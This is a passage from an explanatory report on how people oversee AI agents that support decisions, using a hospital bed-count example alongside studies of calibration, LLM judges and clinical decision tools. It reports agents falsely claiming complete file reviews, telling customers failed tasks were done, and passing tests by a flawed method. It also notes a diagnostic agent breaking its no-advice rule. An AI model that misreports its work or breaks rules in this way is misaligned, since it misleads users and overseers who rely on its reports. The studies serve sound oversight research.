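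Some users switch off the approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent's actions run without approval.

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. These results are much better than those of Anthropic's testers. A likely reason is that a browser shows these warnings only when it detects a specific problem, whereas an agent's approval prompt usually appears because of the type of action, and most of those actions are fine. A prompt that appeared because the bed count disagreed with the closures table would be closer to a browser warning.

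### From commands to recommendations

The automated reviewers in these experiments checked whether an agent may act. Anthropic's reviewer checked for technical dangers, Yan's compared each action with the assigned task, and Hossain and colleagues' software compared actions with a restriction the user had stated. The bed manager also has to judge whether four is the right number of patients to transfer.

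The software needed that stated restriction to work well. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with it, the software detected 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. The bed manager never told her agent that closed beds don't count. To recognise the error without that instruction, a reviewer would have to know how hospitals count beds and that this register includes closed ones. None of the three studies tested a model on that kind of knowledge, so the 89% is weak evidence of how many bad recommendations a model would stop.

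The 0.6 points that people added in Anthropic's test may not carry over either, because the testers had no special knowledge that the reviewer model lacked. Suppose half of an agent's bad proposals exceed its authority and half rest on wrong figures. If a reviewer model stops 89% of the first kind and none of the second, it stops about 45% overall. A manager who recognises 30% of the wrong figures from her knowledge of the wards would raise that to about 60%. These shares are invented, but they show why a person can add little when reviewing commands and still be valuable when reviewing recommendations.

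The findings about people should transfer more easily, since they concern how people read and answer prompts. A manager who sees many similar prompts will probably become habituated to them, whether they concern files or patients, and an "ask" rule will still leave her to decide later. Showing what a proposal is based on should also help, although the evidence for this is weaker. The volunteers who used the ledger could compare each action with a written restriction, while a manager often has to supply the standard herself. A prompt for her might quote her original question, list the four requests, and give the count of 72 beds they depend on. Noting that this count came only from the bed register might be enough to remind her of the closures.

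Users also need more choices than "approve" and "refuse". The single transfer from surgery is correct even on the true figures, so the manager may want to send that request and hold the other three. If she refuses all four, her refusal doesn't show whether she objects to the number, the timing or transferring patients at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting an entire approach. The agent could then recount the beds if she rejected only these requests, or look at postponing operations if she rejected transfers altogether.

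## Showing users how well the system performs

A manager reading a prompt about four transfers would check the bed count more carefully if she knew how often the agent miscounts beds. To learn this from test results, she needs the interface to show the agent's accuracy on this kind of question, the number of test questions, the date of the test, the agent's usual mistakes, and some sign of whether Saturday's question resembles the ones in the test.

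### What a single score leaves out

Suppose the hospital's analysts test the agent on 50 questions about ward capacity and it gets 47 right, or 94%. Fifty questions are too few to pin the figure down. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.94), n is the number of questions (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 84% to 98%. (A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 87% to 101%, which is a good reason not to use it for scores near 100%.)

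The interval also assumes that future questions will be like those in the test. Suppose the errors fell as follows.

| Test questions | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wards with no closed beds | 46 of 46 | 92–100% |
| Wards with closed beds | 1 of 4 | 5–70% |
| All | 47 of 50 | 84–98% |

If a maintenance programme began and half the manager's questions were about wards with closed beds, accuracy at these rates would be about 63%. Four questions are far too few to estimate the rate for closed beds, but they are enough to justify a warning. A useful display might read "Ward capacity: 47 of 50 right, September 2026. Wards with closed beds: 1 of 4. Two of the wards in this question have closed beds."

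The last sentence of that display is the hardest to produce, because the software would have to check the closures table, and it could then subtract the five beds itself. For weaknesses that nobody has found yet, the interface can only show how the question differs from those in the test, for example that no test question concerned a weekend.

A score also depends on what the testers count as correct, so a supplier could advertise different figures for the same run. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had GPT-5.1 answer 1,534 questions by querying databases. The benchmark's own rule marked 54% of the answers correct. It requires exactly the same result as a reference query, so it rejected some answers only for their form, such as 0.83 instead of 83%. A language model grader that allowed such differences marked 73% correct,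 after leaving out unclear cases, and a rebuilt version of that grader marked 83%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An interface can also show a confidence figure with each answer. If the figures are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked "80%" will be right. The Brier score measures how close the figures come to the actual outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

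Suppose an agent gives ten answers, seven of them right, and reports 90% confidence in each. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10, or 0.25. The table compares this with two other ways of reporting confidence in the same answers.

| Confidence reported | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
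| 90% for the seven right, 20% for the three wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5. A manager needs scores with a high AUROC to choose which answers to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores don't help her choose.

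A confidence score that looks like a probability may not match how often answers are right, and a higher score may not mean a more reliable answer. Venkat and Anjali audited a production system's confidence score, which combined several checks on each answer. Answers that scored between 0.9 and 1.0 were right 84% of the time, and those between 0.7 and 0.8 only 37% of the time. But the 534 answers that scored exactly 0.59, because they had failed a serious check, were right 70% of the time, so a user would have been wrong to trust a 0.75 more than a 0.59.

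### Asking the agent how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
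|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have replaced all three, and agents succeed far more often on easier tasks, so the gap between estimated and actual success may be smaller in a current decision-support agent. The low AUROCs are the more serious problem. A hospital could correct general overconfidence by comparing past estimates with past results and scaling the estimates down, but this would not raise the AUROC because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order.

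Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution leads the model reviewing it to give higher estimates. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the drop was about the same for good and bad solutions, so the instruction did not help the model tell them apart.

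*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence tend to make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verification keep their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The bed register is a tool for gathering evidence, so finding 72 rows in it could easily make the agent more confident in a wrong count.

### Asking several times

Software can estimate how reliable an agent's answer is by running the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, instead of asking the agent how sure it is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared the two methods for three models on questions that required combining several documents. Agreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' own confidence ratings.

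Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for improving it. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. For three of the four models tested, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one percentage point. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of the questions got consistently wrong answers, which more runs would not expose.

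*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a small test. A consistency check ranked answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but when the software used it to decide which answers to replace, it made over four times as many model calls and changed no outcome. A system can therefore be good at identifying doubtful answers without being able to produce better ones.

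For database questions, software can compare the results of the queries. It can also compare the tables and columns they use, as *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Venkat and Anjali found that nearly all the useful information in the score they audited came from agreement among five runs. They wrote a simpler rule based on that agreement and finalized it before testing it on a second set of questions. Under this rule, the software shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five runs agree and no other check finds a problem. It adds a warning if three agree and withholds the answer if fewer than three do.

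In the second test, the rule withheld 9% of correct answers, compared with 49% for the original score, but it also withheld fewer of the wrong answers (36%, compared with 55%). Based on the published percentages, about 31 of the 73 wrong answers appeared with no warning. These figures are provisional because a language model graded the answers as right or wrong, and people checked only ten of its grades.

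Some errors repeat because the data doesn't contain what the agent needs to know. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, and every run could repeat that answer. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears in the site code.

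The bed count has the same weakness. If four runs return 72 and a fifth, which uses the closures table, returns 67, the rule would show 72 without a warning. The message "One run in five found 67 beds" would be much more useful to the manager than "80% agreement", because it gives her a number to ask about.

### Training something else to estimate it

A separate estimator can learn from past runs which signs precede failure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarise each run in 48 numbers, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words at each step and on features such as the number of steps. A simple statistical model estimates the chance of success from these numbers. On difficult science questions, this method had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 when the agent stated its own confidence.

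On a harder set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. An estimator can get this result largely by learning that the agent usually fails on such questions. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

Developers can train the agent itself in a similar way, by rewarding confidence that matches the eventual outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The trained agent's confidence often predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it less reliably distinguished good from bad attempts at the same task. The bed manager might therefore get a useful general warning that questions about closures are risky, but a less reliable warning that a particular count is wrong.

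### Agents that report work they have not done

An agent also makes a claim about its performance when it reports that it has finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on tasks that required reviewing a set of files. For each file, they checked the log to see whether the agent had received at least one line unique to that file, which is a lenient test of whether the agent had read it.

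In a study by Smyth and colleagues, agents asked to review sets of files left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't disclose the gap, although it was instructed to report how it had scoped the review. The other 152 reports admitted that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The study used large, intricate sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are higher than ordinary requests would produce. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work.

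An interface can expose this kind of false report fairly easily. If an agent claims to have reviewed a company's 40 supplier contracts, the software can count the opened files in the log and display "31 of 40 opened" beside the claim, without using a model to judge it.

A claim that an action succeeded is harder to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. They made this false claim in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs but in 3% of the failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Other differences between the tasks may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that the bed manager would benefit from seeing confirmation from the other hospital's system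 instead of from the agent.

Advani then asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. No combination of model and instructions had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the task. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and explicit checklists made little difference. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. Developers had already replaced some of the judge models before the results came out, but a newer judge that reads only the agent's messages would be at risk of the same error.

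### A language model as the judge

Many teams nevertheless use a language model as a judge, because people can't read every answer. In a typical interface, an analyst writes a criterion, the judge scores some answers against it, and the analyst reads a sample and corrects the scores or the criterion. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes such a tool, where the judge can score each answer on a scale or choose the better of two. Users test and refine a criterion on a few cases before applying it to a larger set.

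The criterion usually changes during this process. Shreya Shankar and co-authors called this change "criteria drift" in their 2024 work on EvalGen, an interface that proposes criteria based on the user's analysis of outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) explains that people often discover what they want to measure only by reading the outputs. The hospital's analysts might start with "names every ward that will run short", read ten answers, and realise they also need "counts only open beds".

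*Who's Keeping Score?* presents a newer interface, Attune, which also builds criteria from examples. It adds comparisons within and between groups of answers with the same score, because a scoring rule has to cover every answer. If the analysts decide that an answer loses two points for missing a ward, they still need to decide how to score one that names the right wards for the wrong reason.

People who know the subject can find problems that developers miss. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts saw a chatbot's answers beside the judge's ratings, found disagreements, and made the criteria more descriptive. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and that their standards drifted between rounds. A hospital that can compare an answer with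 what actually happened has a better check than a second opinion.

Changing a criterion also means that old scores can't be compared with new ones. If the analysts add "counts only open beds" and rescore the same 50 answers, the total may drop even though the agent hasn't changed. The interface should show which version of the criteria produced a score. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends documenting what a judge is supposed to measure, how the criteria capture it, and how the team validated any new criteria.

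The sample that people review has to include answers the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 180 of 200 answers and correctly fails the other 20. If the analysts check only the failures, they will find no mistakes in the judge's verdicts and report 90% accuracy. If they also check 30 of the passes and find six wrong answers, the estimate falls to 72%, because about 36 of the 180 are probably wrong.

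A judge is most likely to pass a wrong answer when it makes the same mistaken assumption as the agent, such as that every registered bed is usable. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the judge passes 95% of the correct ones. If it catches 80% of the errors, only about 2% of the answers it passes are wrong. If it catches 10% because it usually makes the same mistake as the agent, the figure is between 9% and 10%, but users see the same green tick.

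Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether an agent would succeed before it began work. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Venkat and Anjali found that agreement was a better guide to correctness when they added a second model family. Adding judges, even from another family, would not supply the closures table, so the hospital would do better to give the judge that table than to add a third judge.

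### What people do with the figures

In 2019, Ming Yin and co-authors found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could change once people had seen the model perform. A bed manager who has seen the agent answer 40 questions correctly over several weeks, while all the beds were open, might give less weight to a line of small print about closures.

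The way a system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a simulated search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Overreliance fell but did not disappear. More impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Expressing doubt only helps if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong, and the self-assessments described above give little assurance of that.

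Mark Steyvers and co-authors reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less when the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence. An agent that writes three paragraphs about a bed count may therefore seem more reliable than one that writes a single line.

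Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tested showing people GPT-4's explanations of a model's advice instead of a confidence figure. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from models that were right 76% and 62% of the time, respectively. Each explanation described how one fact about the person might support the advice. The explanations did not significantly improve participants' decisions, whether shown one at a time or all together. In a second experiment, software chose which explanations to show, using a model of how people react to them. Accuracy rose, overreliance fell, and participants saw fewer explanations.

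Showing everything didn't help, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 was instructed to justify the advice whether it was right or wrong. The result indirectly supports a short display for the bed manager. A one-line warning that the agent fails on wards with closed beds, shown when a ward has closed beds, would probably help the manager more than a permanent page of test statistics.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

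Software can also act on a confidence score by sending every answer below a threshold to a person. A higher threshold catches more errors but creates more work. The figures below apply the published rates for Advani's word-counting classifier to 1,000 runs that the agent reports as successful, about 70 of them falsely. They assume each review takes four minutes.

| Share sent to a person | Cases to review | False successes among them | Review time | Review time per additional false success |
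|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 3.3 hours | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 6.7 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 62 | 13.3 hours | 33 minutes |

Doubling the share reviewed from 10% to 20% adds 100 reviews but covers only 12 more false successes, which the reviewer still has to recognise. If reviewers recognised 54% of the errors, like the people who checked finished answers in the third Magentic-UI study, stopping each additional error would take about an hour. An organisation might spend that hour to prevent a lost hospital bed but not a late refund.

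Advani reports that the classifier finds 72% of false successes when it flags 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. That comparison exaggerates the difference. The published rates imply that about 7% of runs were false successes in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

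A threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. In Venkat and Anjali's first set of questions, answers based on an empty query result were right only 6.5% of the time, so an empty result was a good reason to refer the question. In their second set, such answers were right 73% of the time. Advani's classifier also did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks, and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome to recover most of the loss. A hospital will probably need to label a similar number of its own cases before it relies on a threshold.

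The threshold can also depend on how much time reviewers have. The bed manager has time to check only five answers in a shift, so a threshold that refers ten will leave five unchecked or all ten half-read. Each referral should include its reason. In Venkat and Anjali's system, every warning names the check that caused it, so a manager would know to look at a faulty join instead of starting from the beginning.

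No threshold will send the closed-bed error to the manager for review if the agent reports high confidence in its count and gives the same count on every run. She could use one of her five reviews each shift to check a random answer from those the software classifies as safe. If 6% of those answers contain the error, as in the analysts' test, there is about a 71% chance that her random checks over 20 shifts will include at least one.

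## Studies of professionals using AI advice at work

A random check helps only if the person doing it can recognise a mistake. Unlike the bed manager, who knows her wards, most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task. Studies of clinicians, recruiters, lenders and scientists better show what such knowledge adds. However, few of these studies involve an agent that plans and acts, and in the largest ones a model checks the person's work rather than the person checking the model's.

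### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's comments in the medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares visits in early 2025 with 57 clinicians who had the tool to visits with 49 who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

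An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields, such as the diagnosis or the medications. Penda had first tried running it just before the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to change it.

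The comments have three colours. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a comment that the clinician can open or ignore. Clinicians must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but they don't have to change their plan. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. It also had to raise the threshold for red alerts, which at first appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history.

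Penda mainly measured the share of visits "left in red", in which the last comment in at least one category was red. It could calculate this for both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool. At the start, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then sped up the software, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

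Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for the main period, which began after the first month.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
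| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. The coaching probably explains some of the later improvement, but the faster software might too.

The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (a median of about 600 characters at the end of the study, compared with 490), so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a note contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

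When the last comment on treatment was green, the physicians still found an error in 34% of cases, compared with 68% when it was red. For investigations, they found errors in about 30% of cases whether the comment was green, yellow or red.

Penda reviewed seven safety reports from the group with the tool and concluded that following the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm in three of them. In one of these, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts had recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts didn't yet appear reliably and the software wasn't recording acknowledgements.

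### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes soon followed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days.

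Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the group without the tool and 90 in the group with it. WEMU's radio report *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could mistake for a fall in the share of patients whose treatment failed.

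Failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, one of the researchers told WEMU. Some clinicians in the control group may also have already learned from the tool, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended.

Experts again rated the notes higher with AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, puts this result in its title. But the researchers also checked prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs separately, and found no difference between the groups.

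Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told WEMU that she took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. In this case, the alert helped because it prompted her to examine the boy, which gave her evidence the model didn't have. A bed agent could similarly ask the manager to check one ward in person.

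### Better notes, but not necessarily better decisions

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study in two Nigerian clinics to test whether feedback from a language model improves health workers' decisions or only their notes. Community health workers saw a patient, wrote a plan, received the model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient, decided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

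The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative.

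The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient. For tests and prescriptions, the recommendations were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's (their signal detection sensitivity was near zero). The researchers had trained them to expect flawed advice and adopt only what they agreed with.

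The health workers had also committed to their own plans before seeing the model's feedback, a remedy researchers propose for overreliance. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so the remedy may have helped somewhat, but it evidently wasn't enough for people who lacked the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. They said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, and they knew their plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment. A manager who has ten years' experience counting beds and has to find room for the patients may do better.

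Even people trained to use AI can still miss its errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and co-authors, physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the group that saw only correct recommendations. The trial had only 44 participants. It shows that physicians failed to correct many of the errors, but because no group worked without AI, it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone.

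### A physician overseeing a diagnostic agent

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, an agent that interviews a patient by text but has instructions not to give individual medical advice. It writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits these on a separate screen and decides what to tell the patient. The patient and the physician don't need to be available at the same time.

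The study compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both doing the same job under the same rules. A physician reviewed the work of all three. In 60 simulated consultations, raters preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans. The reviewed notes and messages were also better when g-AMIE had written the drafts.

That result reflects both the draft and the physician's review. A good final message may mean that the physician corrected a poor draft or that the draft needed no correction, and only the first would be evidence of effective oversight. g-AMIE followed the rule against giving advice 90.0% of the time, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so in roughly one consultation in ten the simulated patient received advice before any physician had reviewed it.

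The reviewing physician also depends on the questions g-AMIE asked. g-AMIE scored 64.2% on eliciting "red flag" symptoms, which suggest something dangerous, while the two human groups scored 40.0% and 51.7%. If nobody asked about chest pain, it will be missing from the case summary, just as closures are missing from the bed manager's count. The physician can fix this by editing the summary only if they notice the gap and can go back to the patient. The simulation also left out physical examination, which is how Njeri found the heart murmur.

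### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

In medicine, the model is usually designed to produce the result the person wants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a harder case, in which the overseers may share the system's faults. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

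The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. A third decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had them from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

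People followed the two models equally often, in 55% of cases according to the conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. A coin toss would have agreed with the model about half the time. But the generic model influenced the outcome. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

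Participants overrode the biased model in almost half of the cases, but their overrides weren't aimed at its bias and didn't remove it. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The problem lay as much in people's intentions and the organisation as in the interface, and the warning about discrimination had not solved it.

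This experiment tested simple classifiers, not agents. They scored each applicant on six characteristics and displayed the scores, so there were no steps to inspect or interrupt. The finding still matters for decision support because agents also produce rankings. If an agent that manages hospital beds ranked patients for transfer and put those who speak little English first, a manager might override many of its choices for other reasons and leave that pattern in place.

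### What an override rate can and can't show

How often staff reject an agent's advice is easy to count, but it may be a poor measure of oversight. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and co-authors reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were sensible, such as when a doctor already knew about an interaction and was monitoring it. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing unhelpful alerts may also dismiss an important one.

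A low rate is just as hard to interpret. The share of advice that people override is

(share wrong × catch rate) + (share right × false refusal rate)

so very different situations can produce the same number. In each row of this invented example, staff override 100 of 1,000 recommendations.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
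|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful staff | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Good agent, staff who override at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Poor agent, staff who object only to obvious errors | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

To tell these apart, someone has to judge a sample of the decisions. Agweyu and colleagues did this for 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. Experts rated the model's advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

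| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The override rate in this study is 23% if partial compliance counts as following the advice, and 80% if it doesn't. By the experts' standard, most of these overrides were mistakes. A hospital that saw only the 23% figure might have concluded that its staff were using good independent judgment.

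The experts worked from the records, though, and the Nigerian study shows how much a reader of notes can miss. One clinician in the first AI Consult study complained that prescribing injections still triggered red alerts after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others objected to advice to use drugs their clinic didn't have. If a clinician had a good reason of this kind but didn't write it down, an expert could easily judge the override unjustified, so a short "reason for override" field would help.

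The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult should have given a warning and didn't, the failure that the closed beds illustrate.

During the first month at Penda, 60–65% of visits didn't end in red, and the rate was about the same for clinicians who had the silent version and never saw an alert. Without that comparison, the rate might have looked like good compliance. A hospital introducing a bed agent could likewise run it unseen for a month and record how often the manager's decisions already match its advice.

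Another difficulty is that Penda made the left-in-red rate a target by telling clinicians how their rates ranked. A clinician can lower the rate by improving the care or by adding whatever words clear the alert. Physicians' ratings of the notes improved at the same time, which is reassuring, but those ratings also depend on how the notes are worded.

### Scientists auditing, monitoring and steering agents

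These studies mostly concern advice that is given all at once. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) give the most detailed account of work that an agent does over many steps. They spent time with a computational biology team that was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory analyses of fruit fly behaviour. They use episodes from the team's work to explain three kinds of oversight.

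Auditing an agent's steps after a run can reveal errors that don't show in the final result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed an automatic test. When the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly instead of the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

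A bed agent that counted every registered bed would also give the right answer on any day when no beds were closed. Auditing only wrong answers would not reveal this method, because there would be none to audit until beds were closed for maintenance. The hospital therefore also needs to audit the steps behind some correct answers, which can be slow. In an example from another study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

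The second kind is real-time monitoring. In one task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, quickly checked the agent's work by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs. When a fly walks, one line should rise as the other falls, so if they don't follow that pattern, something has gone wrong. He also liked using a simple speed threshold to separate the two states, because he could check it by eye on the graph.

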